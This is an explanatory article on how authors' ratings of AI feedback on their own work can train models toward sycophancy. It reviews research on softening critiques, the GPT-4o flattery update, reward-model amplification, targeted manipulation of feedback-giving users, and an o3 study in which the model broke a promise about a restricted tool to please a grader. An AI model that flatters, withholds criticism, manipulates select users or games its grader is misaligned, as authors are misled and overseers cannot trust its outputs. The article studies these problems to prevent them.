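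In the standard self-affirmation exercise, people pick a value that matters to them and describe three or four occasions when it was important and made them feel good about themselves. A comparison group writes about something neutral, or about a value they don't care much about. The chosen value should be unrelated to the threat, a rule for which Critcher, a psychologist who studies the exercise, reports experimental support. Praising a student's prose before criticizing it is therefore not self-affirmation.

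In one early experiment that Sherman and Cohen describe, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read a persuasive article against their own position. Those who had done the exercise criticized the research less, suspected less bias and moved towards the article's view. In another, sexually active students watched a video about AIDS, and 50% of those who had done the exercise bought condoms afterwards, compared with 25% of the others.

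A 2004 experiment by Correll, Spencer and Zanna is more relevant to critiques because it varied the quality of the arguments. The exercise made people more open to strong arguments against their position and more likely to reject weak arguments in favor of their position. If authors respond the same way, the exercise should help them tell valid criticism from invalid criticism, as well as making them more willing to accept criticism overall.

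Larger collections of evidence are less encouraging. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015) pooled 34 tests of whether people accepted health messages, with 3,433 participants. The exercise increased acceptance by 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.31). If a randomly chosen person who had done the exercise were compared with one who hadn't, the first would be more accepting about 55% of the time. The effect on behaviour was larger, at 0.32 standard deviations, but came from a different set of tests.

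In politics, the exercise has had almost no effect. Lyons, Farhart and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, combined experiments by separate research teams on conspiracy beliefs, party hostility, opinions of news sources and similar outcomes. The pooled estimate of any extra effect among the people who should have felt most threatened was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.006. They had asked colleagues for unpublished "file drawer" studies, which may overrepresent failures in the same way that journals may overrepresent successes. Some of the experiments also gave people no threatening information.

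Self-affirmation also had no statistically detectable effect on any outcome in the study closest to a critique of someone's work, Wu's doctoral thesis *Soften the pain, increase the gain* (2020). In that study, 480 people did one of several short activities before revising an essay that had received harsh feedback. Distraction improved people's mood and their opinion of whoever gave the feedback, and writing about their feelings encouraged them to revise.

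Timing may explain why self-affirmation sometimes fails. *When self-affirmations reduce defensiveness* (2010) found in four experiments that the exercise may work only if people do it before they start responding defensively. A chatbot that offered it to someone already arguing with the critique would probably be too late, and few users would write about their friendships before every critique.

The exercise is still useful for research, but studies would need to be much larger than in the invented example, where the assumed reduction was 0.5 points, or a third of a standard deviation. If the real effect is 0.17 standard deviations, as it is for health messages, a study with one rating per person would need about 17,000 people instead of 4,500.

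### Adding a positive summary

A developer can more easily change the critique itself. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* reports an experiment in which 137 people wrote a 250-word cover letter for a social media job. Three to seven days later, they received a 150- to 200-word critique from GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to be strict and harsh. For about half of them, the critique ended with a 50-word summary that restated the same feedback positively. The researchers also told each person that their letter had scored either 4 or 2 out of 5, with the score chosen at random. Everyone then revised the letter and answered questions.

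| Average rating (1–7) | Critique only | Critique and positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| How positive the feedback was | 3.92 | 4.74 |
| Autonomy while revising | 4.41 | 4.98 |
| Competence while revising | 4.39 | 5.02 |
| Fairness of the feedback | 5.45 | 6.17 |
| Quality of and effort in own revision | 5.15 | 5.62 |

The first row shows the researchers' measure of emotion, but the question was about the feedback rather than the writer. The results for autonomy and competence are better evidence that the summary changed how people felt, because those questions were about their own experience of revising.

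The summary didn't reliably change how useful people found the feedback or how expert they thought the reviewer was. It didn't improve the letters either. Two raters who didn't know the study's purpose scored the revisions similarly across groups, although writers who had seen a summary thought more highly of their own revisions. A low score made people change more of the letter, but the extra changes didn't reliably improve it.

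Participants' confidence in their writing (self-efficacy) fell in all four groups, and neither the summary nor a high score reliably reduced the drop. People could feel capable while making the changes and still think less of their writing in general afterward. Every participant received harsh criticism, so the experiment can't show how much confidence they would have lost just from struggling with the letter a second time.

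The paper's example summary shows the risk of presenting the positive version alone. The critique told one applicant that a "crucial omission" was their lack of direct experience in creating social media content. The summary reminded the applicant to "detail your experience with social media platforms", as if they had the experience and might forget to describe it. It also left out the critique's point that the applicant hadn't connected two biology degrees to the job. These changes did no harm here because the full critique appeared just above the summary.

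Positive feedback may not work best at the end. In another of Wu's experiments, 270 people wrote a story and received several pieces of feedback in different orders. Putting the negative feedback last improved their mood and their opinion of the feedback. The cover letter experiment doesn't contradict this, because it compared a summary at the end with no summary. A developer who wants to include both praise and criticism should test the order.

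### Giving reasons for a score

Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, tested a different kind of change, which was to explain the judgement instead of cheering up the reader. They compared three ways of presenting feedback from GPT-4.1:

- an overall score with a general comment;
- a rubric, meaning a table of criteria such as organization and vocabulary, with a score for each but no reasons;
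- iRULER, which uses the same kind of table but lets people click on a score to see why the work got it, or on a higher score to see why it didn't get that one and what edits would earn it.

In the first experiment, 48 students revised essays that the researchers supplied. In the second, 36 students wrote marking rubrics from scratch and got feedback on them.

| Average result | General comment | Scores without reasons | iRULER |
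|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied essays: helpfulness (−3 to 3) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Supplied essays: correctness (−3 to 3) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Supplied essays: gain in quality (0–100 scale) | 16.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Own rubrics: helpfulness (−3 to 3) | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Own rubrics: correctness (−3 to 3) | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

For the essays, people rated iRULER more helpful than either alternative. They also rated it more correct than the general comment, but not reliably more correct than the other alternative. The model that gave the feedback also produced the quality scores, using the same criteria, which could favour people who had followed its advice. But two English tutors scored half of the essays, and their scores agreed closely with the model's total scores. People who had used iRULER also improved more at revising without any AI.

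The essay experiment didn't test ego threat because participants revised essays they hadn't written. The second experiment comes closer to testing it because the students had made the rubrics themselves. They gave their lowest ratings to the version that scored their work without giving reasons. In that experiment, iRULER's advantage over the general comment wasn't statistically reliable. Few students probably cared deeply about a rubric for judging advertisements, but this evidence suggests that developers who add scores to a critique should also add reasons.

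### Putting distance between author and text

Another approach is to make the work feel less like the author's own. *Reducing Psychological Barriers to Peer Critique Through AI-Based Style Transformation* (2025) proposes that an AI rewrite a student's text in another style before classmates criticize it. The student revises the rewritten text, and the AI then puts it back into the student's style.

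In a test of the first step, 191 university students wrote essays about Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, and ChatGPT made four new versions of each. The students felt the most ownership of the original and a proofread version, less of versions in an academic or a casual style, and the least of a version with added evidence. Criticism of the logic and persuasiveness of the academic and casual versions caused less discomfort than the same criticism of the original, and criticism of the version with added evidence caused the least.

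One possible explanation for that last result is that if ChatGPT supplied the evidence, criticism of the argument is partly criticism of ChatGPT. The researchers still prefer the academic and casual versions, because students may not find it meaningful to revise a text so far from what they wrote. Restyling also prevents some criticism. A reader who sees only the restyled essay can't tell the scholarship student that her own voice is flat.

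Restyling could be more useful in research. Researchers can't randomly assign who wrote an essay, but they could randomly assign authors to get the same critique of either their original essay or a restyled version. If authors accept more of the critique when they feel less ownership, that would be evidence of self-protection, provided non-authors think the critique fits both versions equally well.

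### Rewording a criticism without weakening it

Most critiques will reach authors without exercises or restyling, so the wording matters. Here are three versions of the criticism of the student's essay:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Harsh | "Did you even reread this? You gave up engineering because you disliked it, and by the end it's your ambition. You can't hold an argument together. This alone could lose you the scholarship. Explain what changed your mind, or cut one of the two claims." |
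| Reworded | "The essay opens with you giving up engineering because you disliked it, and ends with engineering as your ambition. This alone could lose you the scholarship. Explain what changed your mind, or cut one of the two claims." |
| Weakened | "Your relationship with engineering is a fascinating thread! You might consider saying a little more about how your feelings developed." |

The second version removes the insult and the remark about her ability, which would turn her attention from the task to herself, but still identifies the fault, its severity and the remedy. The third version never mentions a contradiction, and a student with a deadline could reasonably ignore it.

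Chen and colleagues cite research in which people responded better to supportive or optional phrasing than to direct corrections. However, optional phrasing such as "you might consider" is accurate for a matter of taste but understates a fault that could lose her the scholarship.

A developer could check rewordings like this:

1. Before rewording, record the fault and where it is, its severity on a fixed scale, and the remedy.
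2. Give the work and one version of the criticism to readers who haven't seen the other version. Ask them what is wrong, how serious the critic thinks it is, and what the author should do.
3. Reject the rewording if readers miss the fault, report a lower severity than readers of the original do, or think that a necessary change is optional.
4. Include some versions that somebody has weakened on purpose, to find out how often the check catches them.

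Suppose 20 readers see each version and rate the severity from 1 to 5. The harsh version averages 4.2, the reworded one 4.1 and the weakened one 2.3. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error for a difference between two versions is about half a point. The check would easily detect the weakened version but could miss a slight softening. A developer who rewords thousands of critiques should therefore also look at the average change across all of them.

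Readers should judge the critique as a whole as well as each criticism in it. Even when a critique describes five faults accurately, they can seem minor after three paragraphs of praise.

### Asking at once or after revision

An author who rates a critique straight away records her first reaction, before she has tried the advice. After revising, she knows more about whether the advice helped, and she may also have calmed down.

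The evidence on timing is indirect. In the experiment by Swann and colleagues, the verdict affected mood less when people answered other questions first. In Wu's experiment, a distracting activity improved opinions of the person who gave the feedback. An author may therefore give a higher rating later, even without learning anything new about the critique.

Collecting ratings after people revise doesn't remove the effect of presentation either. The people who wrote cover letters gave all their ratings after revising, and those who had seen a positive summary still thought the feedback was fairer. They also overestimated how much it had improved their letters by more than the other writers did. So an author's opinion after revising is a poor substitute for having someone else compare the drafts.

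None of these experiments had some authors rate a critique before revising and others afterwards. A company could easily do this by randomly varying when the rating prompt appears. It would have to count people who never revise as well as those who come back with a new draft.

### One score or separate questions

In the cover letter experiment, the positive summary raised ratings of fairness but not of usefulness or the reviewer's expertise. A single thumbs-up rating would have combined the three, and a developer might have concluded that the summary made the feedback more useful.

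But people may give similar ratings even when asked separate questions. In Bai and colleagues' two experiments, the average ratings for helpfulness and correctness differed by at most 0.1 points in each of the six groups. Perhaps the more helpful feedback was also more correct, or perhaps people formed one general impression and based both ratings on it.

More specific questions might help. An author can answer "Was this feedback correct?" from a general impression, but would probably reread the text to answer "Does your essay open and close with contradictory claims about engineering?" A developer could test this by asking some users only for an overall rating, others only the specific questions, and a third group both.

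### Whole critiques or single criticisms

Authors often accept part of a critique. One person in the cover letter experiment "completely ignored the rudest parts" but added the specific numbers the critique asked for. Another ignored the generic advice and followed the specific suggestions. A thumbs-down from either person would also have counted against the advice they used.

Rating each criticism separately avoids this. Teo and colleagues' review system let authors do that, but the study didn't test whether authors judge a criticism differently when they rate it alone. Going through the faults one by one could keep authors' attention on the argument, or it could make them relive the experience of being criticized. It also takes longer, and the authors who do it may be the calmest or the angriest.

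A short version could cover only the two or three most serious criticisms, with the questions "Is this true of your draft?" and "Will you change it?" for each. The scholarship student could answer yes to the first and no to the second, because she agrees about the CV but has run out of time.

Ratings of single criticisms can't replace a rating of the whole critique, because an author can't rate a criticism that the critique left out. The response that only praised the student's essay would get no bad marks on this form, even if it had missed the contradiction.

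## What training on these ratings teaches a model

If authors choose gentle critiques even slightly more often, the reward model gives gentleness higher scores, and training makes high-scoring responses more common. The model may then soften its criticism much more often than you would expect from the authors' choices.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose authors compare pairs of critiques that describe the same fault, one plain and one softened, and choose the softened one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the softened critique's reward score is then higher than the plain one's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

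Training doesn't just maximise this score, because a model that did so could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, so that training maximises

average reward − penalty weight × distance from the original model

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward / penalty weight), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out of the odds, which leaves

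odds of softening after training = odds before × e^(reward gap / penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.2, the exponent is 0.405/0.2, or about 2.03, and the odds rise 7.6-fold. If the original model softened 20% of its critiques, the odds go from 0.25 to 1.90, and the share goes to 65.5%. The result depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty weight | Odds multiplied by | Share of critiques softened |
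|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65.5% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 93.5% |

The authors' preference is the same 60% in every row, and it doesn't set a limit on how common softening can become.

This calculation assumes that all softened critiques get one score and all plain ones another, that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, that training reaches the best solution, and that no other signal affects the reward. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, so the calculation is a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

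The result also depends on whose choices the developer uses. In the earlier invented example of pairwise choices, non-authors picked the favourable version of a critique 60% of the time, and authors picked it 80% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.2, training on the non-authors' choices would raise the share of favourable critiques from 20% to 65.5%, while training on the authors' choices would raise it from 20% to 99.6%. Training amplifies the authors' preference whether it comes from sound objections or hurt feelings.

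### When training amplifies agreement and when it doesn't

In practice, some softened critiques score much higher than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general case. They were interested in responses that agree with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any feature that a response either has or lacks, including softening. Let p be the share of responses with the feature before training. Let M₁ be the average of e^(reward / penalty weight) among responses with the feature, and M₀ the average among those without it. Then:

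change in share = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / [pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀]

In the example, p is 0.2 and M₁ is 7.6 times M₀, which gives the same rise of 45.5 percentage points.

Training increases softening only if M₁ is larger than M₀. If the reward model scores plain critiques high enough, training makes softening rarer. Training changes little if the original model almost never or almost always softens, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a model that is confident of an answer whatever the user thinks.

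Comparing average scores can be misleading, because M₁ and M₀ give extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose all plain critiques score 0. Most softened critiques score −0.2, but one in twenty is so charming that it scores 1. Softened critiques then average −0.14, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect training to reduce softening. With a penalty weight of 1, training does reduce it slightly, from 20% to 19%. With a weight of 0.2, training raises it to 66%, and nearly all of the softened critiques are the charming kind.

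When the penalty is large, the averages are enough to predict the direction, and Shapira and colleagues show how these averages depend on raters' preferences. For each pair of responses in which one agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the one that agrees. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when these log-odds average above zero.

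Softened critiques can win most comparisons and still become rarer after light training. Suppose a softened critique wins 60% of the time against nine out of ten plain critiques, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which points out a disastrous flaw. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so light training would make softening less common. Occasional strong reactions against a misleading critique can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for gentleness.

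Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. Agreement got the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

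Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the request rates the answers, as with author ratings. They didn't test this. They reason that someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it, an explanation that doesn't depend on ego threat. The student who failed to notice that her essay contradicts itself might honestly think the praise was more accurate.

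### The GPT-4o update

The best-known real case is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing on April 28. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including changes to memory, fresher data, and the new signal from users' thumbs ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

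The invented example shows how this can happen without any change in what users prefer. Suppose a second signal, based on accuracy, scores plain critiques 0.5 higher than softened ones. User ratings favour softened critiques by 0.405, so plain critiques lead by about 0.095 overall, and training reduces softening from 20% to 13%. If the developer halves the weight of the accuracy signal, softened critiques lead by 0.155, and training instead raises softening to 35%.

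OpenAI had three chances to catch the problem before release:

- Its tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.
- A small number of users tried the new model, and the results suggested that they liked it.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

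The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was badly suited to finding the problem because, if people's ratings favour agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in a trial that measures those ratings.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Neither account compares versions of the update with and without the thumbs signal, and OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The episode is good evidence that optimising for users' approval can make a model agree with them more. We can learn little from it about ego threat, because the ratings came from conversations of all kinds, and people can enjoy agreement without feeling threatened.

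### Evidence in the preference data

Researchers had already found a similar tendency in earlier ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset that records which response a person preferred. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature mattered when the others were equal. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

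Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose. But people also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. If softening had an effect of this size, authors would choose softened critiques only 56% of the time, but training with a penalty weight of 0.2 would still raise the share of the model's critiques that are softened from 20% to 45.5%.

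In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues had crowd workers compare two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One reply agreed persuasively, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The workers usually preferred the correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. When they preferred agreement, it probably wasn't to protect their own self-image, because they hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves. They also couldn't look anything up, so the persuasive replies probably fooled some of them.

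The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored a reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the reply correcting the misconception included an explanation, the correction usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. If this carries over to critiques, criticism that gives its reasons should be less likely to score below praise.

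Sharma and colleagues also tracked how sycophancy changed during training. They had models comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, and measured how much more positive the comments became when the user liked the text, and how much more negative when the user disliked it. This tendency, which they call feedback sycophancy, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, though some sycophancy was already present when that stage began. Two other kinds of sycophancy decreased when they used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model.

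### Evidence that ratings aren't the main cause

Some reward models reduce flattering feedback. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, ran a similar test with poems, using a reward model to choose the best of up to 32 comments. Feedback sycophancy rose with UltraRM but clearly fell with Starling-RM.

They suggest two explanations. One is that UltraRM learned partly from human preferences, while Starling-RM learned only from an AI system's preferences, which may have spared it some human bias, although that AI system was itself inclined to sycophancy. The other is that Starling-RM, the smaller model, wasn't capable enough to learn the preference for flattery. However, a model that its developers had trained against Starling-RM by reinforcement learning was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from. The same reward model can apparently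 have different effects depending on how a developer uses it.

Much of a model's sycophancy may also come from stages other than preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three families of open models after successive stages of training. The largest increase generally came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses before any training on preferences. Preference training added little or nothing in most cases. On one measure, the sycophancy of the OLMo 3 model rose by 8.0 percentage points in fine-tuning, 2.2 in preference training, and 11.7 in a later stage that normally rewards answers that pass automatic checks. If the example critiques in fine-tuning are all encouraging, a model could learn to soften criticism without anyone rating a critique.

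However, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3's sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training. It attributes the increase largely to the AI models that wrote the training responses rather than to people's ratings. The trained model's sycophancy depended on how sycophantic the models that wrote the chosen responses were compared with those that wrote the rejected ones. A model might therefore learn to criticize gently from another model, even through preference data unrelated to criticism.

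Some of the disagreement between these studies may come from how they measure sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that counting how often a model changes its answer mixes up how far the user's claim moves the model and how firmly it already held the answer. Suppose one model gives its answer a probability of 55%, another gives its answer 95%, and a user's objection lowers both log-odds by 1. The first drops to 31% and changes its answer, while the second drops only to 87% and doesn't. Counting changed answers makes the first look much more sycophantic, although the objection shifted both models' log-odds equally.

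These studies weaken the case that ratings are the main source of sycophancy in current models. They don't show that training on people's ratings of critiques of their own work would be harmless, since none of them used such ratings.

### Softening, withholding and vagueness

A model trained on these ratings could learn at least three different habits. These are some ways it might treat the contradiction in the student's essay:

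| Habit | What the model might write | Ratings that could teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Softening | "The change in your feelings about engineering could be slightly clearer." | Authors prefer a gentler statement of the same fault |
| Withholding | Comments on the CV paragraphs only | Authors prefer critiques with fewer faults |
| Vagueness | "Some parts of the essay could connect better." | Authors mark down specific criticisms and find little to object to in general ones |

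A model can learn to withhold criticism even if raters only very slightly dislike each additional fault it mentions. Suppose an essay has five faults, and the original model mentions each with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. If the reward falls by 0.1 for every fault mentioned and the penalty weight is 0.2, training lowers that probability to 71%. The chance that a critique mentions all five falls from 33% to 18%.

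A model could learn to be vague even if authors rated its criticism completely fairly. An author who gives a thumbs-down only to false criticisms will rarely give one to "some parts could connect better", because that is true of almost any essay. A specific criticism could be wrong and get a thumbs-down.

The reward model may introduce a preference for vagueness that people don't have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared the choices of four reward models with those of people. For vagueness, tested mostly with scientific questions, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half the pairs, because they favored vague answers much more strongly than people did. They favored sycophantic responses about as strongly as people did. Training may therefore make critiques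 vaguer because the reward model overrates vagueness, and softer because it has learned what people like.

When used as judges, GPT-4o and two other general-purpose models chose the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These are older models, but the result is a reason to be careful about replacing authors' ratings with AI ratings.

### Repeat use

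Companies also want users to come back, and users who give favourable ratings are more likely to do so. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied heart-shaped "Love" reactions to Meta's AI chatbot. New users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the responses they got on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-down ratings went with 7% lower odds. This doesn't show that pleasing responses made people return, because someone who already liked the chatbot would be more likely both to give hearts and to come back. But the correlation still gives companies a reason to train on hearts, as Han and colleagues did.

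They trained a reward model to predict the hearts and gave it different weights alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also said goodbye unnecessarily, because people often give hearts at the end of a conversation. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. Han and colleagues mention personal writing among the areas where hearts cluster, so some hearts may have come from people like the student. The researchers didn't study critiques separately.

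*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of another commercial chatbot, reports similar trouble with thumbs ratings. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, and skipped it when the chatbot asked a clarifying question. A model trained on those ratings would learn to ask fewer questions. That could make its critiques worse, since authors often reject AI criticism because it misses what they were trying to do, and asking them is the easiest way to find out. The developers concluded that models that predict user ratings were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, and used them only as one of several scores for ranking responses.

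Commercial pressure doesn't always favour flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people say they are more willing to return to an AI that takes their side, but a student who loses a scholarship may stop trusting the chatbot that praised her essay. A company that measures only the first few weeks might miss that loss of trust. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

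Training on users' ratings may also teach a model to treat some users differently from others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. These cases were artificial and fairly extreme, but a model could learn in the same way to withhold criticism only from people who mention weeks of hard work, and its critiques would still look candid on average.

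### Learning to please the grader

In all these examples, the model picks up a habit that earned high scores during training. A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader wants and provide it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

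Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards a certain style of code while users or the company's leaders want the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. If both copies tend to use the style that their own documents say the grader rewards, the model is seeking the grader's approval and not just copying a style it has read about.

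Later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents put users in conflict with the company's leaders and involved no grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little during training.

The same pattern appeared when honesty was at stake. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it:

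| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The graders in the documents were automated, and the tasks were about coding and honesty, so this isn't direct evidence about critiques. But it suggests another way author ratings could matter. A model that seeks approval and has picked up the idea that people reward gentle feedback might soften its critiques even if its own preference data contained no author ratings. If it inferred that a tester wanted candour, it might be candid only during the test.

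Researchers could adapt the method to check this. They would give one copy of a model documents stating that graders reward encouraging critiques while writers want blunt ones, and give another copy documents stating the reverse. Both copies would then assess the same essays, which have known faults. If the first copy mentioned fewer of those faults, that would show that the model's candour depends on what it expects graders to reward.

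## Correcting the ratings before training on them

Universities had this problem before AI developers did, because students rate the teachers who grade them. In *Debiasing Evaluations That Are Biased by Evaluations*, Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024) quote a book on grading which found that instructors can often double their odds of a high evaluation by giving A's instead of B's or C's. They also quote a study in which the teachers whose students did better afterwards got the worst evaluations. People who submit articles to journals may be no better as raters. In a 2002 study that Wang and colleagues cite, they were much more satisfied with the peer reviews when the journal accepted their article, but their satisfaction was not associated with the quality of the review.

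A developer who suspects that authors' ratings of AI critiques work the same way can change who rates the critiques, replace the ratings with outcomes, adjust the ratings statistically, ask for them earlier, or change what training rewards.

### Choosing who rates

The simplest change is to have someone other than the author rate the criticism. At NeurIPS, Goldberg and colleagues found that only authors clearly gave higher scores to more favourable reviews. But this fully solves the problem only if raters prefer praise because they have a stake in the work, and Shapira and colleagues suggest two sources for such preferences. A rater may share the user's mistaken belief, which is less likely when the rater didn't write the request. Or a rater may not share the belief but still choose the more supportive response to help the user save face. For example, a paid annotator who reads that a student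 spent weeks on her essay might pick the praise out of kindness.

Experts can better judge whether a criticism is correct, but padding raises their scores too. In the padding experiment at NeurIPS, senior reviewers scored the padded reviews 0.39 points higher than the originals, while ordinary reviewers scored them 0.58 points higher. Experts are also expensive. The 45 scientists who judged AI peer reviews in the study described earlier spent nearly ten minutes on each criticism, so judging 10,000 would take about 1,600 hours. Users would also have to let strangers read their private drafts, and the users who agree may be those who feel least threatened.

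AI raters are much cheaper than human raters. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses a written set of principles, Claude's constitution, to rank responses during training. The principles don't guarantee good rankings, though, and in the comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose sycophantic responses more often than people did.

An obvious objection to all these raters is that authors know their aims better than outsiders do. This is true, and the software developers who rejected AI comments often said that the code was like that on purpose. But knowing what an argument is for doesn't make someone a better judge of whether step four follows from step three. A team can give each question to the people best able to answer it:

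| Question | Who answers |
|---|---|
| What is this piece of work meant to do? | The author, before seeing the critique |
| Is the criticism correct, given that aim? | Experts who have read the author's answer |
| Was the apparent fault deliberate? | The author, with a reason that experts can check |
| Was the wording respectful? | Non-authors |
| Was there time to act on it? | The author |

If the scholarship committee asked applicants to list their achievements, the student can say so, and an expert can check the instructions and mark the CV criticism as wrong. Some aims can't be checked. If she says she meant the voice to be flat, it would be safer to leave the criticism of the voice out of the training data than to guess whether she did.

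### Using outcomes instead of opinions

A team can avoid asking for opinions by scoring a critic on how many planted faults it finds, whether the code passes its tests after the author follows the advice, or whether blind readers prefer the revised draft. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward based on unit tests or proof checkers favours agreement over accuracy, the test was badly specified and can be fixed. A reward model, by contrast, may favour agreement even when it predicts people's preferences perfectly.

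Some evidence suggests that finding planted faults is related to a review's overall quality. Goldberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wrote a fictitious medical manuscript with known flaws and sent it out for peer review. Editors tended to give higher ratings to reviews that reported more of the flaws, though the relationship was moderate.

A score based on finding faults needs a penalty for false alarms, and the size of the penalty matters a lot. Suppose a critic earns 1 point for each real fault it names and loses k points for each false criticism. If a suspected fault has probability p of being real, naming it earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. This is positive whenever p is greater than k/(1 + k):

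| Points lost per false criticism (k) | It pays to name a suspected fault if the chance that it is real exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |

With k at 0.25, training would reward criticisms that are wrong almost 80% of the time. With k at 4, it would teach the model to withhold a fault it is 75% sure about. The team also has to weight faults by severity, because otherwise two misplaced commas would count for more than one contradiction.

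Blind comparisons of drafts work for writing, where few faults can be checked with a test. They assume that the author revises, has the skill to do it, and started with a draft that had room to improve. In Naveed and Fain's email study, drafts written with candid and default feedback were almost equally good, so a model trained on those scores would have learned mostly from noise. A critic could also get the highest score by supplying finished replacement paragraphs, even if the author understands nothing about what was wrong.

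Outcomes are probably the best choice for code and formal reasoning, where tests already exist and one test can score thousands of critiques. For a personal essay, readers have to judge the outcome too, so using outcomes saves little work.

### Adjusting author ratings for the verdict

If a team already has author ratings, it can try to remove the effect of the verdict afterwards. Wang and colleagues developed an algorithm for this and published a short version in 2021. They designed it for course evaluations, where the university knows each student's grade. With critiques, the developer knows each verdict. The algorithm splits every rating into three parts:

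rating = quality + bias + noise

Quality belongs to the thing people are rating, and bias is the effect of the outcome on the person rating it. The team doesn't have to say how large the bias is. It only has to supply an order, such as "nobody who received a critical verdict is biased upwards more than anybody who received a favourable one". The algorithm then looks for the qualities and biases that make this total as small as possible, while keeping the biases in order:

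sum of (rating − quality − bias)² + λ × sum of (bias)²

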